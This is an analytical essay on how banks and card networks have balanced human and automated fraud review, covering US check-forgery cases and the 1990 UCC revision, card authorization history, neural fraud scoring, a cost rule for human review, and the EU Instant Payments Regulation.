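The most detailed figures come from a Rhode Island case. In early 1985 an employee of Zapata Corporation stole some of the company's blank checks and began forging them, mostly for between $150 and $800. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank paid them from March until July, when Zapata examined its statements closely. By then the forged checks totaled $109,247.16. The statements had begun to show forgeries in early April, so the bank had to bear the loss on forged checks it had paid before April 25. In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National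 Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided who had to bear the rest.

Until 1981 the bank's staff had examined every check by hand. By 1985 they examined the signatures on:

- every check for more than $1,000;
- checks between $100 and $1,000 that gave some reason for suspicion, such as a warning from the customer or too little money in the account;
- a random 1 percent of the other checks between $100 and $1,000.

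The bank thus combined threshold, exception and sample review. Experts testified that most American banks did something similar and that this bank was cautious, since most others set the threshold at $2,500 or more. An industry consultant added that comparing signatures was tedious, difficult work that nobody liked, and that banks misplaced fewer checks when they handled them less often.

The change saved the bank about $125,000 a year. The vice-president in charge of Zapata's account testified that forgeries had cost the bank $10,000 to $15,000 a year when staff examined every signature. According to the bank's feasibility study, the cost would stay in that range under the new system.

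The bank had a wide margin for error. Extra forgeries would have had to raise its annual losses by $125,000 to cancel the saving. That would have meant an increase from $10,000 to $135,000, or 13.5 times the old level, or from $15,000 to $140,000, a little over nine times. If the study had been badly wrong and losses had tripled from $15,000 to $45,000, the bank would still have saved $95,000 a year.

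Taken at face value, the testimony also suggests that clerks had saved the bank almost nothing by inspecting small checks, which matches what Western Bank told the Oregon court. But the bank forecast the "after" figure rather than measuring it, and the court accepted the forecast because Zapata offered nothing to contradict it. The opinion does not report how many forgeries the clerks caught before 1981, or how many were later found in the 1 percent sample.

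A bigger problem is that the figure may leave out forgery losses that customers had to bear under section 4-406. The testimony was about "the Bank's loss", which the opinion does not define further, and the natural reading excludes customers' losses. If so, the new system could have let through many more forged checks without raising the bank's figure much, provided that customers were slow to notice them.

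Zapata's forged checks came to more than seven times the upper estimate of the bank's annual loss, and somebody lost that money whichever way the court ruled. One additional fraud of this size each year would have used up 87 percent of what the bank saved by dropping inspection. We do not know that dropping inspection led to any additional fraud, because the old clerks might have missed these forgeries too. We can conclude from these figures that the change saved the bank money, but not that it saved money for the bank and its customers combined.

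Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote the opinion in the bank's favor. He compared the cost of a precaution with the losses it would probably prevent, a test American courts often use to define negligence. Under this test, a bank is not negligent if it declines to spend $125,000 to prevent $5,000 of forgery. Breyer observed that nobody lines the base of the Grand Canyon with soft nets. Zapata had argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant and had offered no estimate of the extra losses, so it could not show that they outweighed the savings. Because the technology had changed, Breyer set aside older decisions that seemed to require a look at every check, including one from 1939 about a teller's duty to learn a customer's signature.

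### Wilder: how many checks a person still saw

The bookkeeper of Wilder Binding Company forged 42 checks to herself between December 1983 and June 1984. Each was for less than $1,000, and Oak Park Trust and Savings Bank paid checks below that amount without looking at the signature. According to the Supreme Court of Illinois in *Wilder Binding Company v. Oak Park Trust and Savings Bank* (1990), the bank processed 8,000 to 11,000 checks a day, of which 650 to 750 were large enough to inspect. A person therefore saw roughly 6 to 9 percent of the checks.

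Two lower courts had ruled for Wilder, and the Appellate Court of Illinois had followed the Oregon decision. It held that a bank could inspect every signature, a sample, or none, but that a bank that skipped inspection had to absorb the cost of forgeries rather than pass it to its customers. The state supreme court reversed this ruling without finding that the bank had been careful. It decided that a trial was needed to establish whether the bank's practice was general banking usage. As evidence of general usage, the bank had offered an officer's statement that at least four other banks around Chicago did the same.

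Justice Calvo dissented, objecting that other banks' habits could not settle the matter. He quoted a legal treatise's warning that even an entire industry "cannot be permitted to set its own uncontrolled standard". The bank had argued that mailing statements to customers was a way of detecting forgeries. Calvo replied that customers already had a duty to read their statements, and that a bank could not rely on that duty to fulfill its own.

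Calvo and Breyer agreed that a whole industry could be careless. Calvo did not ask for item-by-item review, but he wanted every check to face "some probability of examination". He gave the Rhode Island bank's system as an example, although he would not say that it was always enough. They differed over what the customer had to prove. Breyer expected evidence that the savings did not justify the extra losses, whereas Calvo thought it was enough that the bank had no system for checks under $1,000.

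Only one of the two banks inspected a 1 percent sample of checks. Such a sample is nearly useless against a single forged check but more useful against a series. It has about a 34 percent chance of including at least one of 42 forged checks. The Zapata forger must have written roughly 140 checks or more, since few were for over $800, and the sample had about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of those. A clerk would still have had to recognize the forgery. Sampling would also often catch a fraud late, because a forger has about a 50 percent chance of passing 68 checks before one is picked. At Oak Park, a 1 percent sample would have added about 75 to 100 checks a day to the roughly 700 already inspected.

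Breyer's comparison of costs seems the better way to decide how much to inspect, but it needs to include customers' losses, and the bank is most likely to have that data. The Illinois appellate court's rule would have dealt with this indirectly, because a bank that pays for every forgery it misses has reason to count them all. But the rule would also have given customers less reason to read their statements, and they know whom they meant to pay, while a clerk can only compare handwriting.

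### Inspection that existed on paper

Manufacturers Hanover Trust, a large New York bank, lost *Putnam Rolling Ladder Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1989) even though its clerks looked at every check. An assistant bookkeeper at Putnam, a ladder company, had passed 37 forged checks worth $48,094. During the same months, the bank also paid five Putnam checks with only one signature, although the account required two. The bank's bookkeeping manager testified that a clerk compared about 4,200 checks with the signature cards in a four-hour shift, which is less than four seconds per check.

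The trial judge found that this pace left no realistic chance of detecting forgeries, and split the loss equally between bank and customer. The Court of Appeals agreed that the bank had been careless but ruled that the Code did not allow the loss to be split, so the bank bore all of it. The bank might have defended itself by proving that other banks inspected checks the same way, but it offered no such evidence.

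The bank that looked at every check lost, and the one that looked at 1 percent of its ordinary small checks won, mainly because of what the parties in each case proved. The Illinois staffing figures suggest that the banks also differed greatly in how much attention they gave each signature they inspected. At the New York pace, two clerks could have gone through every check that reached Oak Park in a full day. Oak Park had five full-time employees and some part-timers to verify about 700 checks. Even if they had other duties, they could spend far longer on each signature than the New York clerks could.

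In *New Jersey Steel Corporation v. Rupert Warburton*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1995, Midlantic National Bank had good written rules, but its tellers ignored them. A computer consultant stole blank checks from New Jersey Steel, forged the signatures and made the checks out to invented firms such as "M.M. Systems". He deposited them in the account of his own business, which had a different name. Midlantic held both that account and New Jersey Steel's. Between November 1989 and October 1990 he did this 14 times, with checks of $19,083 to $64,147, and took $571,931.90.

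Midlantic required tellers to read the endorsement, the writing on the back of a check that directs where the money should go, whenever a customer deposited five checks or fewer. Two tellers had to initial any check over $10,000. All 14 checks exceeded that amount, but none were initialed. Experts testified that tellers often relaxed the "Know your endorser" rule for regular customers who stopped to chat. No threshold or sampling rate would have helped, because the rules already required tellers to review these checks.

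The steel company had not examined its statements either, but the court made Midlantic bear the entire recoverable loss, which the trial judge had put at $247,264.15. The court declined to decide whether banks in general must look at checks. It found Midlantic at fault because the bank had adopted a procedure and not followed it. The decision gives banks a reason to enforce their review rules, but also to avoid writing rules they may not be able to enforce.

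### Why the forger was usually an employee

In all of these cases the forger worked for the customer, as a bookkeeper, another employee or a consultant. In several, the forger also controlled the customer's review of its statements, which was supposed to back up the bank's inspection. Wilder's bookkeeper reviewed the statements, and Putnam's assistant bookkeeper reconciled them. New Jersey Steel's consultant replaced the forged checks in the statement envelope with old genuine ones, and persuaded the company to replace its manual reconciliation with a computerized one that he ran.

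This pattern reflects which disputes reach a court. If a stranger steals a checkbook, the customer will probably notice at the next statement and the bank will usually have to refund the money. Section 4-406 becomes important only when forgeries continue for months, which is much easier for someone inside the business. We therefore cannot use litigated cases to estimate how common forgery was, or how often customers caught it in time. The cases also leave out forgeries that clerks caught, because those customers had nothing to sue over.

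The cases may also make inspection look less useful than it was. An employee who sees the genuine signature every day can learn to copy it, and witnesses for banks in Oregon and New Jersey said the forgeries were too good to spot. The New Jersey judges doubted this, since the bank's staff were supposed to be better at spotting forgeries than a layperson. A stranger's forgery might be cruder and easier for a clerk to recognize, but these courts did not examine one.

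### The 1990 revision

The American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which sponsor the Uniform Commercial Code, settled the main dispute in 1990. Greenberg quotes two scholars who said the original drafters pictured a bookkeeper with a green eyeshade carefully examining each check. Americans wrote about 56 billion checks in 1990.

The new section 3-103 defined ordinary care as following the reasonable local commercial standards of one's business. Under a special rule, a bank that processes checks by automated means does not have to examine a check if skipping the examination does not violate the bank's own procedures and those procedures do not "vary unreasonably" from general banking usage.

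The official comments, reprinted in the National Consumer Law Center's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking*, leave little doubt about the purpose. The comment on section 4-406 rejects decisions that treat a failure to look at signatures as automatically negligent, so the Oregon ruling no longer applies. The stated reason is that automated processing lets banks handle a great volume of checks "at a lower cost to all customers". Under the comment on section 3-103, a customer may still prove that a bank's procedures are unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair. The new definition would not help Midlantic, because its tellers broke the bank's own rules.

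The revision also ended the all-or-nothing result. If both sides are careless, a court now divides the loss according to how much each contributed to it. Suppose a customer ignores its statements, the bank then pays $10,000 of further forgeries, and a court finds the bank 30 percent responsible. The bank now bears $3,000 of that loss, instead of the full $10,000 it would have borne under the old rule. The revision also helped customers by raising the maximum time allowed for catching a repeat forger from 14 days to 30. The bank still bears the loss from an ordinary forgery that the customer reports promptly, whether or not anyone at the bank looked at the check.

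But the customer's own review became harder. A bank no longer had to return the paid checks. A statement is sufficient if it lists each check's number, amount and date of payment, which the drafters chose because a computer could read them from the magnetic ink line. The payee's name was not in that line, so the statement could omit it. The drafters acknowledged in their comment that this favors customers who keep careful records of the checks they write. If a customer could not reasonably have discovered a forgery from the information provided, the bank cannot use the customer's failure to report it as a defense.

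Greenberg found that the Indiana Bankers Association asked the state legislature to remove loss sharing from two sections on checks to impostors and invented payees, where the old law could leave the whole loss with the customer. The association did not object to loss sharing in section 4-406, where the old law put the whole loss on a careless bank. In *Comparative Negligence Under the Code*, Zekan (1992) argued that the revision protected negligent banks and called for separate legislation to protect consumers.

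### From a few signatures to none

The new definition allowed banks to go further than the Rhode Island bank had. In *Espresso Roma Corporation v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2002), a California Court of Appeal case, an employee had forged more than $330,000 in company checks between October 1997 and April 1999. He printed the checks on his home computer and removed them from the bank statements when he sorted the mail. Bank of America, which processed over a million checks a day in California, no longer examined them individually.

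The bank used fraud filters, but its own expert said they were not designed to catch an employee who forges an employer's checks. The software had not replaced the clerk for this kind of fraud, and the bank relied entirely on the customer to catch it. The customer's expert had called large and small banks in the area and found that they inspected some checks, such as those that were unsigned, caused an overdraft or exceeded a certain amount. The court rejected this comparison. It took its standard from other large banks with bulk processing, and the evidence showed that none of them looked at signatures. The customer bore the loss. The bank could not find the signature cards for the accounts, but this did not matter because nobody had a duty to consult them.

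This is close to what Calvo had feared. If all large banks stop inspecting signatures, a customer cannot point to a comparable bank that still does. The court also had a narrower reason for its decision: the customer had not shown that any of the forged checks would have met the other banks' criteria for inspection.

In *Levy Baldante Finney & Rubenstein v. Wells Fargo* (2018), a Pennsylvania Superior Court judge raised the same concern about endorsements in a concurring opinion, which has no force as precedent. A man had used cash machines on 29 occasions to deposit checks payable to others into his own account, signing his own name on the back. Wells Fargo's policy was not to compare endorsements with payees on such deposits below $50,000. The judge agreed that the customer should have caught the fraud, but argued that a bank without even minimal safeguards had not used ordinary care.

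### New York

New York has not adopted the 1990 revision, though a legislative memo from the New York State Senate reports that every other state has. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-406* (2014) confirms that the old text was still in force on November 21, 2026. A large set of amendments to the state's commercial code took effect on June 3, 2026, but they mainly concern digital assets. Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026) notes that legislators adapted the amendments to the state's own versions of the articles on checks.

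A New York customer therefore still has at most 14 days to report a forgery before they can be held liable for later ones by the same forger, and a bank that lacks ordinary care still bears the whole loss instead of a share. A bank can still defend automatic payment by proving that it is general banking usage, which Manufacturers Hanover did not try to do. If the threat of bearing the whole loss leads banks to keep clerks checking signatures, New York banks should have kept inspecting more signatures than banks elsewhere after the 1990s. The court records contain no such comparison. A bank that operates in many states also has good reason to process all its checks the same way, so the difference in law may have changed who paid for forgeries without changing how many signatures banks inspected.

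## Company and technical histories: card authorization and fraud scoring

While banks were abandoning signature verification on checks, card companies were using automation to examine more purchases. In 1970, bank employees reviewed a card purchase in advance only if the price was above the merchant's floor limit. By about 1989, most purchases that involved two banks went through authorization, including many small ones. People made a smaller share of the decisions, but far more purchases received some examination before they went through.

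### Floor limits and the telephone

The term "floor limit" comes from department stores, where the sales floor could approve a charge up to a set amount but had to telephone the finance department for anything larger. Stearns describes the limits on bank cards as a trade-off between cost and risk. The issuing bank guaranteed payment, so ideally it would have authorized every purchase, but on a small purchase the operator's wages and telephone charges would have cost more than the bank earned. Banks used price and type of shop as rough signs of risk, since an expensive purchase at a jeweler's is riskier than a cheap one at a shoe store.

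For purchases above the limit, an authorization call took five to twenty minutes on average, so some merchants asked the customer to pay by cash or check. Others judged customers by their appearance and skipped the call, or wrote down an old authorization code, which the issuing bank was unlikely to notice. Below the limit, merchants only had to compare the card number with the warnings that banks mailed out. Many didn't, because it was slow and might offend the customer.

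Thieves soon discovered the limits and made many purchases below them. A thief who took a new card from a mailbox could use it for a week or more before the issuing bank saw a sales draft. The customer, who didn't know they had the card, might not receive a statement for over a month. Some merchants submitted small drafts on stolen cards and split the money with the thieves.

In September 1958 Bank of America mailed 60,000 unsolicited cards to households in Fresno, California, and then issued two million across the state in 13 months. It officially lost $8.8 million within 15 months of the Fresno mailing, though the journalist Joseph Nocera put the real figure closer to $20 million. Stearns cites Federal Reserve studies that put total losses on bank cards at $12 million in 1967 and $115.5 million in 1970. Those totals cover more than fraud, so we can't tell from them how much money lower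 floor limits would have saved.

### BASE

Card processors first automated purchases in which one organization served both the merchant and the customer. At National Data Corporation in Atlanta, merchants still telephoned, but a clerk typed in the details and a computer applied rules chosen by the issuing bank. Most banks only wanted the computer to check the card number against a file of bad accounts. Some also had it track the customer's remaining credit and the past seven days of purchases. The average authorization took 22 seconds.

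In 1971 a Midwestern processor, Credit Systems Incorporated, introduced a computer that could approve card purchases but not refuse them. Merchants entered a purchase on a touch-tone telephone and heard a recorded approval if the rules allowed it. Otherwise the call went to a person, who looked at the account on a screen and decided, an early form of exception review. Stearns (2011), in *Automating Authorization*, suggests two possible reasons for leaving refusals to a person: a refusal embarrasses an honest customer, so a person ought to confirm it, or people might not have accepted a refusal from a recording.

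None of this helped much when the merchant and the customer used different banks, because somebody still had to telephone the issuing bank. National BankAmericard Inc., the association of banks that later became Visa, built a network called BASE for these purchases. It went into limited service on April 4, 1973, and was running around the clock by May 1. A request went through four steps:

1. An operator at the merchant's bank typed it into a terminal.
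2. A central computer in San Mateo, California, read the first digits of the card number and forwarded the request to the issuing bank.
3. A bell rang on the issuing bank's terminal. Many banks received so few requests that nobody sat in front of the screen.
4. An employee looked up the account, on a computer or in the printed reports, and typed an answer.

The wait for authorization fell from four or five minutes to 56 seconds, or about a minute and a half if a person had to answer. At the start, only four banks had connected their own computers. At the other banks, BASE automated the telephone call, and an employee still decided whether to approve each purchase.

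If the issuing bank took too long to respond, the central computer approved or refused the purchase itself, using a file of bad cards, a record of recent activity and rules set by the bank. It also held a "VIP file" of card numbers to approve without asking anyone. The banks therefore had to decide in advance what should happen when no reviewer answered in time.

### Terminals and the end of most floor limits

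BASE made authorization calls faster but didn't require merchants to make more of them. Even in 1980, merchants sought authorization for only 12 to 15 percent of purchases in which they and the cardholder used different banks. The rest were below the floor limit.

A cheap terminal on the shop counter changed this. From June 1980 to December 1981, Visa's member banks tested 800 terminals that read the card and dialed the authorization system themselves. An authorization took about 20 seconds, at most half as long as one by voice, and merchants in the test sought authorization for every purchase. They recovered more than 3,000 cards and declined over 10,000 purchases that the old procedures would have allowed. That was only about one extra decline per terminal every six weeks, so a shop assistant looking up every card in a printed booklet would have searched for weeks without finding anything.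 Chargebacks to the merchants fell by 82 percent. These results come from Visa's own report, but some improvement was very likely because nobody would otherwise have examined the declined purchases.

Many merchants still had to be persuaded to buy a terminal, so Visa cut the fee that a merchant's bank pays the issuing bank by about a fifth for purchases authorized through one. Large issuing banks disliked this because they would lose fee income to pay for equipment that mainly helped merchants. They were also content with the printed warnings, which let them charge losses back to merchants who had ignored a warning. Dee Hock, who ran Visa, wanted the banks to commit to authorizing 80 percent of purchases between different banks within five years. He kept the proposal off the agenda of a 1982 board meeting and introduced it after enough likely opponents had left to catch flights. It passed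 unanimously, and Visa reached the goal in seven years.

A public operator might have set different terms. In 1973, Ohio banks asked the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland to run a card payment network, according to Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments* (2024). In 1977, a commission created by Congress recommended that the Federal Reserve stay out, and private networks built the system.

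Banks wanted to avoid paying people to look at small checks and card purchases. In the 1980s, a computer could easily look up a card number and a credit limit, but it could not compare signatures. Banks therefore used cheap automation to examine small card purchases that clerks had never seen, but stopped examining small checks altogether.

### Fraud scoring in the 1990s

Banks wrote simple rules about suspicious behavior to catch thieves whose victims had not yet noticed the loss, since those cards would not be on a list of bad cards. Mellon Bank's computer flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, which caught holiday shoppers along with thieves. A patent application that HNC Software filed in 1992 illustrates the tradeoff between catching fraud and avoiding false alarms with a hypothetical rule. One setting might catch 20 percent of frauds with 200 false alarms for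 each one caught, and a stricter setting only 8 percent with 20 false alarms for each.

HNC's answer was Falcon, a neural network, which is a statistical model that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights until its output fits known results. The company had earlier used such networks to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees. In the patent, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues (1998), in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, describe how the system works:

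1. Developers train the network on two years of past transactions, with about ten honest accounts for every account that had fraud.
2. For each new transaction, the system calculates inputs such as the amount, the time of day, the fraud rate for that type of shop, recent declines, and how the purchase compares with the customer's usual spending.
3. The network turns these into a score for the likelihood of fraud. Accounts above a cut-off go onto a list for a fraud analyst.
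4. The analyst sees the score, the main reasons for it, six months of transactions, and the customer's telephone number with the best time to call.
5. If the detection rate falls too low or false alarms become too common, the system trains a new model.

The person in step 4 was part of the design. *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, from FICO, which now owns Falcon, explains that one purpose of the scores was to help analysts act on the transactions most likely to be fraudulent.

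Mellon installed a competing system from Nestor, and American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported the results in 1993. Under the old rules, staff investigated as many as 1,000 flagged transactions a day, called about 150 customers a day, and found one fraud a week. Seven months after the change, they had about 400 flagged accounts and 120 calls a day, and found four frauds a day. The number of calls per fraud found fell from 1,050 to 30. The time blocked accounts waited for an investigator fell from 11 days to two.

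These figures come from one bank, have no comparison group, and leave out the frauds that staff missed. Still, a 35-fold change is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the analysts' work remained after automation. They made only a fifth fewer calls, but they worked from much better leads.

### Fraud scoring in 2026

Fraud-scoring systems still calculate inputs, produce a score and compare it with a cut-off, but they now use more information and have less time. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the payment company Ant International runs on live card payments. Its inputs include the histories of the customer, the card and the device, as well as links between customers. For example, a customer with an unremarkable history may be using a device that the company associates with fraud.

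The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the histories typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes about 47 on average. Software then combines the score with other rules and returns a decision, all too quickly for a person to take part.

Ant allows the system to intervene in only 0.5 percent of payments, so the cut-off depends on how many customers the company is willing to disturb. To compare models, it randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments, and the company waited to learn which were fraudulent. The new model placed 29.79 percent of the frauds in its top 0.5 percent of scores, compared with 16.52 and 7.39 percent for the older models. When the company then acted on the scores, disputed charges as a share of payment value were about 28 percent lower with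 the new model than with the weakest one.

This is strong evidence that better scoring reduces losses, because payments were assigned to models at random. It also indicates how much fraud a good model misses, since about 70 percent of the frauds scored below the cut-off. Visa has built a comparable model, and *TREASURE* (2025) reports a 111 percent improvement in finding suspicious patterns.

False alarms remain common because fraud is rare. *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, puts the fraud rate at one transaction in a thousand. If that rate applied to Ant's payments, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds. The system would intervene in 5,000 payments, of which 298 would be fraudulent, so about 94 percent of its interventions would disturb honest customers.

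Disputed charges provide the feedback for the next model. When a customer disputes a payment, the company learns that a low score was probably wrong, though often only weeks later. A declined payment provides no such feedback because, as Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) point out in *PixSim*, nobody observes whether it was really fraudulent. A model that wrongly declines a type of purchase may therefore keep doing so. Their simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, avoids this problem by recording which transfers are fraudulent even when it blocks them. Ant's eight weeks without intervention also avoided it, but let frauds through.

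People usually become involved at a second stage. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes one system that screens a payment while it is under way and a slower, more accurate one that raises alerts afterwards. Investigators check these alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. Their review comes after the payment that raised the alert, although it can prevent the thief's next purchase. Telephone operators in 1970 saw fewer frauds but could stop a fraudulent payment while it was under way.

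### When a review is worth its cost

We can work out which payments a bank should send to a human reviewer. Suppose a fraud model estimates a probability *p* that a purchase is fraudulent, and that a fraud that goes through costs the bank *L*. A reviewer recognizes a share *d* of the frauds they see. Each review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay to the customer, and the genuine purchases that reviewers stop by mistake.

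If the bank approves the purchase without review, it loses *p* × *L* on average. If a person reviews it first, the bank pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to the frauds the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the lowest probability at which a review is worthwhile, *c* / (*d* × *L*).

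Review also has an upper cut-off, because the bank can decline a purchase without asking anyone. Declining a genuine purchase costs the bank an amount *b* in lost business and goodwill, so declining automatically costs an average of (1 − *p*) × *b*. Setting this equal to the cost of review gives an upper cut-off of (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + (1 − *d*) × *L*). People should review the purchases between the two cut-offs.

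The following numbers are invented. A purchase is for $500, and the bank loses all of it if the purchase is fraudulent. A reviewer recognizes 80 percent of frauds, a review costs $8, and wrongly declining the purchase costs $80. The lower cut-off is 8 / (0.8 × 500), or 2 percent. The upper cut-off is (80 − 8) / (80 + 0.2 × 500), or 40 percent.

| Probability of fraud | Average cost of approving | Average cost of review | Average cost of declining | Cheapest choice |
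|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 | $9 | $79.20 | Approve |
| 10% | $50 | $18 | $72 | Review |
| 60% | $300 | $68 | $32 | Decline |

The band narrows for smaller purchases because the reviewer's time costs the same while the possible loss is smaller. If a wrong decline always costs 16 percent of the price, as it does here, the band runs from 5 to 33 percent for a $200 purchase and from 10 to 22 percent for a $100 purchase. It disappears below about $72, where the bank should approve or decline every purchase automatically.

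Better scoring can leave fewer purchases between the cut-offs, even though the cut-offs stay the same. Suppose 1,000 purchases of $500 all have a 10 percent probability of fraud, so that 100 are fraudulent. Reviewing them all costs $18,000 on average, including losses from the frauds that reviewers miss. A better model might separate them into 900 purchases at 1 percent and 100 at 91 percent. The bank would then approve the first group and decline the second without reviewing any purchases, and its average total cost would fall to $5,220.

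A better model can also create work for people. If it finds a group with a 10 percent chance of fraud among purchases that all used to score 1 percent, the bank should start reviewing that group. Mellon's experience was closer to this. If each fraud its staff found had saved $500, the average call would have prevented about 48 cents of loss under the old rules and almost $17 afterwards. At $8 a call, only the new reviews would have been worthwhile.

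The rule also explains the history of floor limits. A telephone call took an operator's time and could lose the sale, so it was worth making only for large or risky purchases. Terminals made automatic lookups cheap enough for banks to check a $10 purchase. The cost of human review did not fall in the same way. That may now be changing, since *FAA Framework* (2025) describes an attempt to automate most of a fraud investigator's work with a large language model. If that reduced the cost of a review from $8 to 80 cents, the lower cut-off in the example would fall from 2 to 0.2 percent. Many more purchases would then get a second look, mostly from a machine.

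Reviewers also have to reach the payment in time. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Zeimarani and colleagues built a simulator in which a transfer goes through automatically if no analyst has reviewed it by then. With one fixed method of selecting transfers, 52 percent of the alerts expired before review. Scheduling analysts for the times when alerts arrived reduced this to 2 percent without extra analyst hours. An analyst who recognizes 80 percent of frauds but sees only 48 percent of the alerts catches about 38 percent of the frauds among all the alerts. The *d* in the rule therefore has to cover the whole review process, including staffing, not just the reviewer's skill.

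### What the cost rule omits

*L* is only the bank's own loss, and others may bear part of the total. Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security* notes that US cardholders' liability for card fraud has been capped at $50 since 1970, but banks can pass losses to merchants through chargebacks. If the bank in the example could recover three quarters of each fraud loss from the merchant, its own loss would be $125 and its lower cut-off would rise from 2 to 8 percent. It would then stop reviewing purchases with a 5 percent chance of fraud, even though each $8 review would prevent $20 of total losses on average. The large banks that were content with printed warning lists in 1982 had this incentive. The Rhode Island bank's figures for forged checks probably left out its customers' losses in the same way.

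Wrong declines also hurt people outside the bank. A customer may be unable to pay for a hotel room, and a merchant may lose a sale. The bank notices only if they complain or take their business elsewhere, so it may set *b* too low and decline too many payments. Researchers also have to guess at this cost. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that blocking a genuine transfer does harm worth 50 Brazilian reais plus 2 percent of the amount transferred.

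The rule also treats each payment separately, but scoring errors can be related. If a model does not recognize a new kind of fraud, it will score every instance low. A thousand frauds of $500 could then cost $500,000 before anyone corrects the model, although each payment seemed too safe to review. Operators with binders also made mistakes, but they were less likely to all make the same one at once.

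Many banks also share a supplier. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network* now gives a figure of more than 4 billion cards. Banks pooled their data to train Falcon, as Machine Learning Times recounts, so a fraud at one bank can help the model recognize the next one elsewhere. But a fraud that the shared model misses may succeed at many banks before any of them has enough disputed charges to notice. Human reviewers are only a partial safeguard. They never see the low-scoring payments, and for the others they see the model's score and reasons, which may influence their judgment.

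Finally, the rule takes *p* as given, but fraudsters respond to the cut-offs. Thieves in the 1960s only had to find out a merchant's floor limit. A modern score is harder to work out, but someone with many stolen cards can try different amounts and shops and see which purchases go through. Han and colleagues write that fraudsters continually adjust their tactics, and describe "account-nurturing", in which fraudsters build up a normal-looking history before using an account for fraud. A score of 1 percent may have been accurate for a certain type of purchase last year but be far too low once fraudsters learn that the bank approves such purchases.

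One defense is sample review, in which a bank sends a small random share of its low-scoring purchases to analysts. Fraudsters then can't count on a low score to avoid review, and the results show whether the scores are still accurate. In the example, reviewing a purchase with a 0.1 percent chance of fraud costs $8 and prevents only 40 cents of loss on average. A bank following the cost rule would never do such a review, because the rule doesn't count what the bank learns about fraud its model misses.

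## Laws and rules: shorter deadlines, liability and required human intervention

A bank that follows the cost rule for review needs to know how much of a fraud loss it will bear and whether a reviewer can check the payment in time. Both depend partly on law. Some rules set deadlines too short for human review. Others let the bank choose its procedure but determine who bears the loss when it fails. A few require a delay or give customers a right to a human decision.

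### Ten seconds for a transfer

European banks used to bundle transfers and send them at set times, which gave staff a chance to look into a suspicious one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires euro area banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too, at no higher charge. They had to be able to receive them by January 9, 2025, and to send them by October 9. An instant transfer works like this:

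1. The payer enters a name and an account number. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match and shows the payer the result.
2. The payer confirms. The clock starts when the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour and on any day of the year.
3. The payer's bank immediately checks that the money is there and that nothing else prevents the payment, sets the amount aside and sends the transfer.
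4. The payee's bank makes the money available and confirms this within ten seconds of the start.
5. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank restores the money to the payer's account.

Machine screening fits easily within this time limit, since Ant's fraud model needs only a quarter of a second. A person can meet the limit only with a review as cursory as the New York clerks' signature checks. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious Pix transfer while an analyst looks at it, but the Regulation has no such provision, so the bank has to send the transfer or refuse it.

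The European Union said it passed the law because too few people used instant transfers. Banks had set up a voluntary scheme in 2017, also with a ten-second limit, but at least a third of payment providers still did not offer it. Customers have little use for a payment network that does not reach many of the people they want to pay.

European Central Bank figures show that instant transfers made up 16 percent of the credit transfers that euro area retail payment systems processed in the second half of 2024 (ECB 2025) and 25 percent a year later (ECB 2026). The law probably caused part of this rise. In Finland, where the share reached 12.3 percent, Bank of Finland (2026) attributes some of the increase to the new duties. But the duty to send instant transfers applied only for the last 12 weeks of 2025. The figures also don't show how many transfers staff reviewed. Under the old system, staff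 probably wouldn't have looked at most of these payments either, but they could have held one that worried them.

### Sanctions checks and payee names

The same law forbids one kind of sanctions check. EU sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and companies, and banks must not move money for them. Many banks complied by comparing the payer's and payee's names in each transfer with the sanctions lists. Their software also flagged near matches, because names are often misspelled or shared, and an employee then investigated each flagged transfer. This exception review worked for ordinary transfers, which could wait, but banks automatically rejected every flagged instant transfer because there was no time to review it.

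Eleven banks reported rejecting an average of 3.5 percent of cross-border instant transfers for this reason, and banks estimated that as many as 99.8 percent of flags were false. At those rates, banks would reject 3,500 of every 100,000 transfers, and about seven of those would involve a sanctioned person.

Since January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers have had to check their customers against sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change in the sanctions. Neither the sender's bank nor the recipient's may repeat this check during an instant transfer. If both banks have checked their customers properly, neither party to the transfer should be on a list. Any human review now concerns the customer instead of the payment. Once an employee has established that a customer merely shares a name with a sanctioned person, nobody has to do so again for every transfer.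 The customer's own bank also holds identity documents, while the other bank may have only a name.

The ban on screening single payments covers checks for EU asset freezes and prohibitions on making funds available to listed people. Banks may still screen single payments for money laundering or to comply with other sanctions.

EU officials expected banks to save €5.5 to €7.6 billion a year in labor if instant transfers replaced 50 to 70 percent of ordinary ones. This is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that sanctions screening takes up about half of all compliance labor and consists entirely of checking credit transfers. Even a tenth of that amount would pay for several thousand employees, though.

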